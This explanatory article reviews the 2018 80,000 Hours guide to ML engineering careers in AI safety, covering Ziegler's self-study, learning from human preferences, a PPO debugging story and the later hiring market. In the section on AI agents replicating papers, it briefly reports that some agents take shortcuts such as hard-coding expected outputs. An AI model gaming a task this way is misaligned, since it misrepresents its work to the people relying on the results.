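# The 80,000 Hours guide to machine learning engineering careers in AI safety (2018)

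## What the guide is and which jobs it describes

80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) is a short career guide for programmers who want to work on AI safety, which is research aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. In machine learning (ML), a program learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An ML engineer writes, runs and debugs the code that trains and tests such programs. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on doing good through their careers, published the guide in November 2018 under the byline "Catherine Olsson and the 80,000 Hours team".

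The guide accompanies a long interview, Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), which came out on 2 November as episode 47 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Robert Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, interviewed Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer at the AI company OpenAI. Most of the reasoning is in the interview, while the guide is closer to a checklist of qualifications, study materials and job openings. Ziegler is not an author of the guide, but his six weeks of study before joining OpenAI are its case study. 80,000 Hours added a short update in February 2022, and the guide also became a reading in AGI Safety Fundamentals, a discussion course on AI alignment.

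When the guide appeared, Olsson was a research software engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. She had studied computer science and brain and cognitive science at MIT, then spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience, which she found solitary and slow. In spring 2016 she asked Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, whether he had any jobs. She did a trial project in her afternoons and evenings, left the PhD with a master's degree and joined as a software engineer. By July 2020 she was making grants for technical research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Collins (2020), in *Catherine Olsson '08*, and by August 2022 she was at the AI company Anthropic, where The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022) has her working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. (Open Philanthropy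 has since taken the name Coefficient Giving. It is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, as the organisation notes in its current career review, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*.)

In Wiblin and Harris, Olsson described AI safety as a community of people who like the phrase and do very different kinds of work under it, rather than as a single field. Some were proving theorems about decision theory, while her own team studied adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would still give them the same label but a classifier would not. Research on adversarial examples already had agreed questions and tools, so a competent engineer could start contributing. She thought other problems were still too unformed for more engineers to help. The guide covers the work that engineers could already contribute to.

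### Why a safety team needed engineers

Ziegler's account of his team's work begins with the example of a backflip, and following it requires a few terms. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into its next action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

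All of this assumes that someone can write down the reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI staff spent two hours writing a formula for one, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the resulting flip was much less elegant than the one they got by another method.

That other method came from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind that predates Ziegler's arrival. They trained a second neural network, the "reward predictor" (DeepMind, 2017), to estimate the reward from human choices. Their robot, Hopper, was a simulated single leg that began by moving at random. The software showed a person two one- to two-second clips of its movements, and the person picked the one that looked more like a backflip.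 Training then adjusted the reward predictor to fit all the choices so far, while ordinary reinforcement learning adjusted the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible. These processes ran at the same time, so the person kept judging new attempts.

The step from choices to rewards rests on a formula that works like chess ratings. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the predicted reward added up over the first and the second clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first is then

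$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training fits the reward predictor so that its percentages match people's choices as closely as possible.

Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the backflip alone is weak evidence that anyone could teach a robot this way. Christiano and colleagues had better evidence from standard simulated-robot tasks, in which they hid the true reward from the agent. With 700 human comparisons per task, most of them from contractors who did not know the algorithm, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. It did less well on Atari games. In Qbert, the agent never beat the first level with real human feedback.

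The idea can be explained in a paragraph, but most of the work was in implementing and testing it. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward predictors, rescaled their outputs and assumed that one human answer in ten was random. When they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. Finding a failure like this requires building the system and running it many times.

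Ziegler joined the OpenAI safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer. By his account in Wiblin and Harris, he took over implementation work from the researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving so they could spend more time on the concepts. The team was moving from toy tasks to systems that use natural language, which meant larger projects and more code. The team had also just opened a position for a general software engineer with no ML background, whose tasks would include a website for collecting human training data and tools for managing experiments.

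### Two kinds of job with one list of requirements

The guide divides the openings accordingly. Software engineering roles on safety teams need no ML experience. ML engineering and research engineering roles need someone who can implement and debug learning algorithms. For both, 80,000 Hours asks for:

- a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical field, or comparable experience
- software skills strong enough to pass a Google software engineering interview
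- an interest in working on AI safety
- usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area

The two lists are identical, word for word. A reader who meets the four conditions can apply for the software roles straight away, and for the ML roles after "a few months" of study. So the guide treats machine learning as something a good programmer can add quickly, and the programming itself as the real hurdle. (Passing a Google interview is not a low bar.)

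Job titles did not reliably show whether a role required ML experience. Ought, an organisation that tested ways of splitting hard questions among many people, advertised for "research engineers", but the guide lists it among the employers that did not require ML experience. The same list includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), known mainly for mathematical research on AI safety, which wanted software engineers. DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley were hiring research engineers who did need ML experience. OpenAI's safety team was hiring for both kinds of role.

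The difference may be more than a few months of study. In Wiblin and Harris, Olsson went "out on a limb" and said that most software developers could make the move, and that the usual obstacle was finding the time and money to retrain. But she also said that the skills only overlap with those of ordinary software work. Production code needs exhaustive testing, while research code needs to be quick to change and easy to read, and she thought a background in fast-moving web startups was a good sign. A Google interview does not obviously select for that. Ziegler mentioned good software engineers who had done trials on the OpenAI safety team and found machine learning too much of a pain to continue. One went to work for MIRI. They lacked patience with programs that fail for no visible reason, and neither list includes that quality.

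### Engineers, scientists and four skills

Olsson found job titles less useful than a breakdown by skill, and late in the interview she divided the work into four skills. The table matches those skills to the job titles. She placed research engineers and research scientists herself, while the placement of software engineers is inferred from the guide's description of their jobs.

| Skill | Example | Who draws on it |
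|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Building a dashboard where researchers can view their experiments | Software engineers, for nearly everything; research engineers, for some of their work |
| ML implementation | Turning an idea for an algorithm into working code, or finding out why the code gives bad results | Research engineers, for most of their work |
| Research direction | Choosing which problems and approaches to try next | Research scientists above all; research engineers to some extent |
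| ML theory | Proving a limit on how well a system can learn from given data | Research scientists, on projects that call for it |

In this scheme, a research scientist has more experience choosing questions and leading projects. Olsson thought a person's title often only approximates their strengths when they joined. She also said research teams badly needed management skills, which fit none of the four rows.

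Ziegler estimated that "maybe 75%" of an ML researcher's work is the same as an ML engineer's, such as implementing models, running experiments, tuning and fixing bugs. The researcher also keeps up with the literature and comes up with new directions. He tied the figure to how empirical the field was at the time. He gave it off the cuff, about four months into the job and on a team of roughly six, so it shouldn't carry much weight as a measurement. It does fit his description of his own days, in which he implemented the researchers' ideas but often decided which experiment to run next.

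Olsson's later career is some evidence that the boundary was as loose as they described. In 2018 she said that she was not yet strong at picking a research direction and leading it alone, but was working on it. In 2022 she was first author of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, an Anthropic paper on how language models get better at predicting text when given more of the preceding text.

### Whether to do a PhD

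Both guests in the interview "PhD or programming?" had left a PhD for programming. Ziegler went on leave from Stanford after two weeks. He had little ML background and no research agenda of his own that he thought would make a real difference. As an engineer, he didn't need his own agenda because he could join the team whose approach he judged most promising. Wiblin estimated that a PhD would take four to seven years. Both guests agreed that they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD.

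Both had advantages, though, including MIT degrees. Olsson had done three years of graduate research, and Ziegler had done strong undergraduate research in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software is correct. Olsson also stressed that she was lucky, because OpenAI happened to need people like her in the year she decided to leave. Their example therefore supports skipping the doctorate more than it supports skipping research experience altogether.

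Neither Olsson nor Ziegler advised against PhDs in general. In Wiblin and Harris, Olsson compared academia to a hackerspace, a shared workshop that is very useful to people who bring a project but not much use otherwise. She recommended a PhD to anyone who needed to work closely for years with a mentor who had good research judgement, and a one-year residency at a company to anyone who could manage with less. Ziegler would have considered going back if he had his own research questions and thought a university was the right place to pursue them. Both saw engineering as a possible route into a PhD. They also thought a doctorate in an unrelated technical field could be worthwhile, since it is hard to learn research and AI safety at the same time. Christiano, for example, had done his PhD in theoretical computer science.

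The current 80,000 Hours career review is more favourable to the PhD than the 2018 guide for research leads, who propose projects and set direction, while contributors carry the research out. 80,000 Hours reports that "the vast majority of research leads have a PhD" and calls the degree "practically the default" for aspiring leads. That statistic covers people who already hold these posts, many of whom presumably trained when there was hardly another way in, so it doesn't show an engineer's chances of working up to one. 80,000 Hours also says that contributors can become leads without the degree, and that the line between the two roles is getting blurry at some large labs. The jobs in the 2018 guide are mostly contributor jobs, and 80,000 Hours still thinks that working as a software or ML engineer is often better preparation for those than a doctorate.

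## The self-study route and the six-week case behind it

80,000 Hours set out a course of study for good programmers with no ML experience. The first step, before learning anything, is to find out whether they would like the daily work. The guide points them to two blog posts about its frustrations, Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018) and S. Zayd Enam's *Why is machine learning "hard"?* In Wiblin and Harris, Ziegler suggested a more direct test: spending a couple of days trying to replicate a paper and seeing how painful it is.

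A complete beginner then learns the basics by taking an online course for a few hours a week, either fast.ai's *Practical Deep Learning for Coders* or Google's *ML Crash Course*. People with full-time jobs might find training inside their company, or ask their manager for a fifth of their working time to study. Olsson liked fast.ai for programmers because it gets them to working code quickly instead of starting with the mathematics. She warned that people who go straight to reimplementing papers often get confused, since it's hard to tell from a paper what to build first.

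Reimplementation takes up most of the time. The reader picks one subfield that a target lab works on, such as deep reinforcement learning or defences against adversarial examples, reads a few dozen of its key papers and writes working versions of a few algorithms those papers rely on. 80,000 Hours expected this to take at least 200 hours of focused work, and more for people with less experience. That is five weeks full-time, or a little over three months at 15 hours a week. 80,000 Hours based the estimate on the experiences of people who had taken this path, but doesn't say how many there were or how many gave up.

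### What to leave out

80,000 Hours advises beginners against starting with a long reading list, an original idea or the literature on AI safety, although a conscientious beginner would probably choose one of these.

Olsson said that the people she most often saw fail had no specific target, read a great deal and ended up prepared for no particular job. She suggested aiming to learn to do something rather than to learn a subject. Someone who wants to make a particular algorithm play Atari games can tell when they have finished, unlike someone who wants to "learn reinforcement learning". The key mathematical idea is the gradient, which is how much an output changes when each number feeding into it changes slightly. Olsson thought it far more important to understand what a gradient is than to be able to calculate one, because the software does the calculating. Ziegler got by day to day with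 basic probability, linear algebra and a little calculus.

Established algorithms suit learners partly because they come with published scores and usually public code, so learners can check their own versions. If a new algorithm performs badly, the idea may be poor or the code may have a bug, and a beginner is unlikely to be able to tell which. Much safety research in 2018 had the same drawback. Olsson also worried that people who feel pressure to contribute immediately can convince themselves that whatever they are doing is relevant to safety. In its 2022 update, 80,000 Hours added that newcomers need less knowledge of AI safety than the original guide implied.

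### Ziegler's six weeks

In January 2018 Ziegler was a strong programmer who knew only the basics of machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, how to prepare for a job at OpenAI. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning, compiled by Joshua Achiam of the same team, and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler did this full-time with a housemate for about six weeks.

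They read 20 to 30 papers. Each took about an hour and a half to read and half an hour to discuss, for a total of 40 to 60 hours. Ziegler told Wiblin that he and his housemate worked 12 hours a day in some of the six weeks, so they probably worked between 240 hours (six 40-hour weeks) and 360 hours (six weeks of five 12-hour days). The lower figure is only a fifth more than the 200-hour minimum. Even at 240 hours, reading and discussion took at most a quarter of the time, and most of the rest went into code.

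The algorithms included DQN and PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each available action will bring, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It also discourages large changes in any one update, so that a single unrepresentative batch of experience does less harm to the policy.

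Ziegler and his housemate spent two to ten days on each algorithm, with experiments running in the background. They started each one on very easy environments, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before trying Atari games such as Breakout. Failure on an easy task shows up quickly and usually points to a bug. What counts as easy depends on the algorithm, and some struggle with how long the cart and pole task goes on. Once an algorithm partly worked, they looked for the remaining bugs by rereading the code and tracking many measurements, instead of just adjusting settings until the score improved.

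They took PPO furthest, aiming to match the version in Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of implementations. At first their version scored well below it. When they compared the two, they found that Baselines turned the Atari screen images grey, merged neighbouring frames and stacked four of the results. These details mattered more than some of the bugs they had fixed. In the end they came close to the Baselines score.

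This was a known problem. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex reproduced DQN in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) and noted that scientific papers can't always describe every important setting and engineering solution. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later attributed most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, to code details outside the core algorithm in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). Someone who implements only what the PPO paper describes may therefore end up with a much weaker program. Olsson advised going through public implementations line by line and working out the reason for every choice.

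### The week-long bug

One PPO bug took Ziegler and his housemate a week to find. It involved entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are and is zero if the policy always picks the same action. Their program gave the policy a bonus for higher entropy so that the agent wouldn't settle too early on one behavior. But entropy kept collapsing, even when they turned the bonus all the way up. The cause was a function in TensorFlow, Google's software library, that passed no gradient through one of its two inputs.

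Ziegler didn't explain exactly how they had used the function, so what follows is a likely reconstruction. The function computes the cross-entropy between two sets of probabilities, $q$ and $p$:

$$H(q, p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

The program supplies $q$ directly, and the function computes $p$ from the logits, which are the network's raw scores for each action. If both $q$ and $p$ are the policy's own probabilities, the formula gives exactly the policy's entropy. However, TensorFlow's documentation page for *tf.compat.v1.nn.softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits* specifies that gradients flow only into the logits. Training therefore treats $q$ as fixed, and the gradient on the logits is $p - q$. When $q$ equals $p$, this gradient is zero, and it stays zero even if the bonus is multiplied by a thousand.

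Suppose the policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is about 0.33, which the function returns correctly. The true gradient of the entropy with respect to the two logits is about $(-0.20, +0.20)$, which would make the favourite action less likely and the other more likely. The faulty version gives $(0, 0)$. The program doesn't crash, and a graph of the entropy is accurate, but the bonus has no effect on training.

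Setting the bonus absurdly high was a good test because it distinguishes a bonus that is too small from one that isn't connected at all. If they had tried it on the first day, they might have saved most of the week. Olsson relied on similar checks, such as whether a model can memorise its own training data. If it can't, fine adjustments are pointless. Such checks are especially useful in machine learning because, as she pointed out, a programmer often can't step through the code to find the line where a number goes wrong.

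### How much the case proves

Ziegler is one person, and 80,000 Hours interviewed him after his plan had worked. Wiblin himself raised the problem of sampling only the most successful people. Ziegler had already done research in formal verification, and he had a study partner, the freedom to take months off and direct advice from the head of the team he wanted to join. Even so, he called his knowledge at the end of the six weeks "pretty shaky" and said he had got through the interviews despite being weak on some of the basics. He later wished he had spent a little more time on concepts and mathematics. He expected other people to need somewhat longer, and he didn't think many had tried.

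Rahtz had a harder time. He reproduced Christiano and colleagues' work on learning from human preferences, the source of the backflip example. He planned three months for it as a side project and thought that was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the program to work even in a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Mistakes in how he scaled the rewards and image data delayed him by a couple of months. He spent about $850 on computing, and late in the project he found that settings he had trusted succeeded in only one run out of three.

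Rahtz's eight months aren't directly comparable with Ziegler's six weeks, because Rahtz worked part-time and on a system with several learning parts. He afterwards advised others to choose papers with fewer such parts. He also wondered whether the project had been the best use of his time, because he had wanted to get better at research, but his research ability had hardly improved while his engineering had improved a lot. For readers who want engineering jobs, which are the guide's subject, his experience is more a reason to try such a project than to avoid one.

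At least one listener copied Ziegler's plan. Chan Jun Shern describes in *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* how he heard the podcast in 2020 and studied alongside a full-time job for about 15 hours a week over six months, or 360 hours in total. He spent the first three months on prerequisites before starting the key algorithms, and at the end he still considered himself very much a beginner. According to his website, *Chan Jun Shern*, he went on to do research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, New York University and the Center for AI Safety, worked as a contractor for OpenAI, and then joined Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. That is a second success, though the lab job came only after several research posts.

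This evidence doesn't show whether most software developers could make the switch, as Olsson claimed. She gave no figures, and two successes are weak evidence of how people who never wrote about their attempts fared. According to Ziegler, the engineers who left after trials on OpenAI's safety team were smart people who found that they didn't want to do this work. That is consistent with Olsson's claim if she meant only that most developers have the ability. It also suggests that two blog posts are not enough to test whether a developer would like the work. Ziegler's two-day trial would be a better test, and it takes very little time compared with 200 hours.

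Ziegler did well despite his shaky start. He told Wiblin that he hoped to do more research of his own, and the dblp bibliography (*Daniel M. Ziegler*) lists him as first author of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by September 2019, 16 months after he joined OpenAI. That paper used PPO to train language models on people's choices. METR's staff page (*Daniel Ziegler*) lists three years at OpenAI, including work on GPT-3, and two at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He then led research on AI agents at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and has since left. We can't tell from his career how much of this he owed to the six weeks.

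### What the practice is worth now

The tools in the guide are out of date. Most researchers now use PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, and safety teams mostly study language models instead of game-playing agents. Someone following the same method today would probably start by building a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. ARENA, a training programme in London with free online materials, has participants do this and then covers interpretability, reinforcement learning and the evaluation of language models. It also provides study partners and a sensible order of work, which Ziegler had to arrange for himself. Reinforcement learning is still worth knowing because it has driven much of the recent progress of language models in coding and mathematics (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

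A more serious doubt is whether people should still practise work that AI systems can do. Ziegler and Chan both later helped measure how well AI systems do such work. The publication list *Jun Shern Chan* includes MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on ML engineering, and PaperBench, which tests them on replicating AI research. Ziegler co-authored *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a model's time horizon, defined as the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

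The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The exact lengths are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Even a horizon less than half as long would exceed a working day, and PPO is an easy case because there is so much public code for it.

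AI agents also do the guide's core exercise of replicating papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. In each task, they hid one results figure and gave an agent an hour and a seventh of a powerful GPU to reproduce it. They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to direct a larger coding model. On test papers outside its training field, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5. An AI judge scored the work, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work where the judge favored it. Faraday was better at building the mechanism a paper described, while the other agents were more prone to shortcuts such as hard-coding the expected output.

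Ziegler often chose the next experiment himself at OpenAI, but engineers can no longer count on that work staying with humans either. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Claude can now handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction.

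Models did worse on tasks that needed a new idea or a judgement that couldn't be checked quickly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic tested judgement with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of safety research proposals ranked by experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the rankings 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

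OpenAI's researchers already use GPT-5.6 Sol to debug training systems and run experiments, according to The Decoder, so a working copy of PPO is now of little use in itself. The practice in finding faults may be more useful, because some agents hard-code the results they are meant to reproduce. After losing a week to a bonus that was reported correctly but had no effect, a learner has a better idea of what to check. But writing everything by hand may no longer be the best way to learn this. A learner could instead have an agent reproduce a paper and spend most of the 200 hours finding the agent's mistakes.

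## Approaching teams and getting hired, in 2018 and now

80,000 Hours advised readers of the guide to email the team they hoped to join before putting in most of their 200 hours. The message should set out a specific study plan and ask for comments, because 80,000 Hours expected the team's manager to suggest materials and point out skills the job didn't need. In Wiblin and Harris, Olsson explained that outsiders tend to plan too much because they can't tell which parts of a subject people use at work. Someone in the job might tell them to drop half the plan. Olsson herself had never implemented PPO, the algorithm Ziegler spent longest on, because none of her projects required it.

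The advice takes about an hour to follow by email and can save weeks on a badly chosen syllabus, but it's less clear that strangers would get an answer. Ziegler got his reading list by asking Amodei, but he agreed that it helped to know people at OpenAI already. He also invited listeners to email him. In its current career review, 80,000 Hours still tells people who plan to spend more than about 100 hours replicating papers to get feedback on their choice first, perhaps from a lab they want to join. It also recommends putting the results on GitHub or a blog, where employers can see them. For university research groups, it suggests trying PhD students and postdocs, who answer more often than professors do, and the same is probably true of junior staff at companies.

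The guide told readers to name the research area they wanted when applying, and to check that the employer worked on it. Asking for "value alignment" wouldn't help at a company where nobody studied it. Google AI had no AI safety team in 2018 but did have people working on robustness, interpretability and learning from human feedback, so Olsson suggested searching by research question instead of by label. She also told candidates to be open about what they didn't know, since interviewers would ask about anything they claimed. She had joined Google Brain knowing little TensorFlow and learned it there. Ziegler's team was stricter and had research engineer candidates write a good deal of TensorFlow code in interviews.

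Readers who found no safety role could take a related job and move into safety later, or apply for a one-year residency at a large company. Olsson also suggested startups that used machine learning, because they often take chances on people. 80,000 Hours thought ordinary research engineering jobs at AI labs would probably be harder to get than jobs on their safety teams.

### The market the guide assumed

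OpenAI's safety team had about six people when Ziegler spoke to Wiblin. A second engineer had started two weeks earlier, and another was due the following week. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have had one fewer engineer for at least half a year. People aren't the best judges of how replaceable they are, but the team was hiring as fast as it could find good candidates, so it probably had few alternatives.

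Olsson, who had got in partly because OpenAI happened to be hiring when she left her PhD, was more cautious. She said people struggling to get in might have the skills and just be too early or too late. She also said her own team at Google Brain had plenty more work to do but was short of mentors, because the people who could train newcomers were already giving as much time as they wanted to. The mentor shortage turned out to be a better guide to the later job market than the openings on Ziegler's team.

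Several of the employers and funders in the guide have since closed, merged or changed direction. The table's information on current programmes comes from the 80,000 Hours career review and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post whose author compiled a list of fellowships with the help of an AI model.

| Named in 2018 | What it offered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
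| OpenAI's safety team | Software and ML engineering jobs | Amodei and others left to found Anthropic; OpenAI has a six-month residency and a safety fellowship |
| DeepMind | Research engineering on two safety-related teams | Now Google DeepMind; still a leading safety employer, with student internships |
| Google AI | Research software engineering | Its Google Brain group merged with DeepMind in 2023 |
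| MIRI | Software engineering | Has worked mainly on policy and public communication since 2024 |
| Ought | Research engineering | Spun off its research assistant, Elicit, as a company in 2023 |
| CHAI | Visiting posts of one to two years | Still at Berkeley, with internships and a fellowship |
| Residencies at Google, OpenAI, Facebook, Uber and Microsoft | A year of training in research | OpenAI's lasts six months; Uber closed its AI lab in 2020 |
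| EA Grants | Money to live on while retraining | Closed |

Paid fellowships now do much of what the residencies and EA Grants did. The best known is MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Anthropic's own fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The round starting in January 2027 has five tracks, and according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), applicants need no PhD, publications or ML experience. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming. These stated requirements are lower than those 80,000 Hours gave in 2018.

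### From too few engineers to too few managers

In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic published an appeal for engineers. Jones argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might already have some of the faults that would make later systems dangerous, so researchers could study those faults by experiment. The experiments ran on custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had worked on projects that large. Jones wrote that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining, and that an interest in AI safety was an advantage but not a requirement.

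80,000 Hours linked to this appeal in its February 2022 update and said the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018. The update set a lower bar for knowledge of AI safety, but newcomers still needed some. Jones also asked people he met what they thought about AI and the future, and he wanted a well-thought-out answer.

The tests that employers suggested to potential applicants also changed. In 2018 the benchmark was a Google software engineering interview. Jones later asked whether a person could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major ML library or fix a serious bug in one, because this was close to his colleagues' daily work. 80,000 Hours also reports a rough test from Google DeepMind, which was probably interested in interviewing research engineers who could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A reader who finished the guide's course of study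 would already have come close to taking that test.

"A few hundred hours" is vague, but a stricter limit would be hard to justify. When Wiblin asked about a similar test that Christiano had proposed, Ziegler said the time depended on the paper and on how closely the results had to match. Olsson remembered an engineer at OpenAI who needed a month to debug one algorithm. AI agents can now do such work, so in both newer tests a finished replication is weaker evidence of skill unless the applicant can explain the choices in it.

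80,000 Hours now says that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles "right now", even without a background in machine learning. It also says that jobs are hard to get because there aren't enough managers. A qualified engineer may therefore be turned down because nobody has time to supervise them.

MATS heard the same when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organisations look for people who need little supervision. They have little room for hiring mistakes, and they trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. MATS presents this as a synthesis of impressions, and it has an interest in the result because fellowships like its own supply those recommendations. Still,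 Olsson described the same shortage of mentoring in 2018, before MATS existed.

Leading AI companies also rely heavily on internal hiring for engineers who build safety measures into their products. These engineers must know the company's systems and reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This makes the guide's advice to take a related job and transfer later more useful than it may have looked in 2018, at least when the job is at the right company.

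The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They said experienced engineers notice when an AI system has designed code badly, while juniors often accept the code and someone has to rewrite it later. If that's right, good programmers who move into AI safety have an advantage over people who learn programming and machine learning at the same time.

### What employers advertise for

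The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, from 540 organisations, between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills required. The software engineering tag appears on 758 postings (20.7%) and the research tag on 43%. Both appear on 362 postings (9.9%), so nearly half of the software engineering jobs also called for research skills. This gives some support to Olsson's view that the two kinds of work overlap.

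The mix of postings is different at the big AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek accounted for 645 postings, of which 48.7% called for information security, 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. The 2018 guide barely mentions security. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the job market, notes that very few programmes train people for it. An engineer with security experience may therefore do better to apply with that than to spend months on reinforcement learning.

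The security figure may be partly inflated because, in 2024, 80,000 Hours stopped listing OpenAI jobs other than security and direct safety roles. But this can't explain most of it, because security's share at Anthropic alone was 45.5%. The counts also miss many jobs that never reach the board, include some jobs twice, and treat a posting that covers several hires as one. The tags leave out secondary skills. Most importantly, the counts don't measure how many people apply.

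### How many people apply

Nick (2026) complained in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that every new role on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with top credentials. That is only an impression, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships have acceptance rates below 3%, and that the programmes together are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people in the world were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022.

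MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it took 98 fellows from 1,454 completed applications, or about 7%. For summer 2026, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications and 126 offers, or 5.7%. The empirical track, which is closest to the guide's subject, had 1,683 applicants and 107 offers, or 6.4%. Most of the drop in the acceptance rate came before summer 2025. Over the following year, applications rose by about half and places by less than a third.

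An AI model screened the 2026 applications, and a model also scored those that passed. Of the 2,203 applicants, 1,399 went out at these two stages, before mentors reviewed anyone. The score for the empirical track was

$$\text{score} = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S, \qquad T = 0.50M + 0.30E + 0.20A$$

Here $R$ stands for research skills, $S$ for soft skills and $T$ for technical execution, which combines ML engineering ($M$), software engineering ($E$) and mathematics ($A$). Software engineering contributes $0.35 \times 0.30$, or 10.5% of the total, and ML engineering contributes 17.5%. If each part is scored from 0 to 1, an applicant with zero for research and full marks for everything else gets 0.5. MATS also reduced the research score by up to 40% when an applicant's experience was far from the mentors' topics.

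This is nearly the reverse of the 2018 guide, in which programming was the main hurdle and applicants didn't need original research. MATS trains researchers, so the weights don't apply to someone seeking a software job directly. But engineers who hope to enter the field through a fellowship would probably gain more from a small research project than from another polished copy of a known algorithm.

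Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on one MATS application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors, and received no offer. That is more than a tenth of the guide's 200 hours. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, so successful applicants have good prospects. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that other fellowships may do worse, and that hurried reviewers may reject promising people for fairly random reasons. Olsson's warning about luck applies to these programmes at least as much as it did to OpenAI in 2016.

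### Whether to take a job at an AI company

The guide sends many readers to companies that are trying to build more powerful AI. An engineer who makes training cheaper or a model more useful may help a company release dangerous systems sooner, and its competitors may then speed up too. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* calls jobs at these companies an important option for people who want to reduce the risks, but it warns of "a risk of doing substantial harm" and says readers should probably avoid some roles. 80,000 Hours first published the article in June 2023 and revised it in May 2024 because the events of the previous year had made the organisation more concerned (Koehler, 2024).

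Critics wanted 80,000 Hours to go further. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the organisation's job board included lobbying and engineering support roles at AI companies, and argues that OpenAI's push for larger models had led Google and others to compete. In July 2024, Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise meaningful safety work. Raemon also opposed listing Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case for removing them was less clear.

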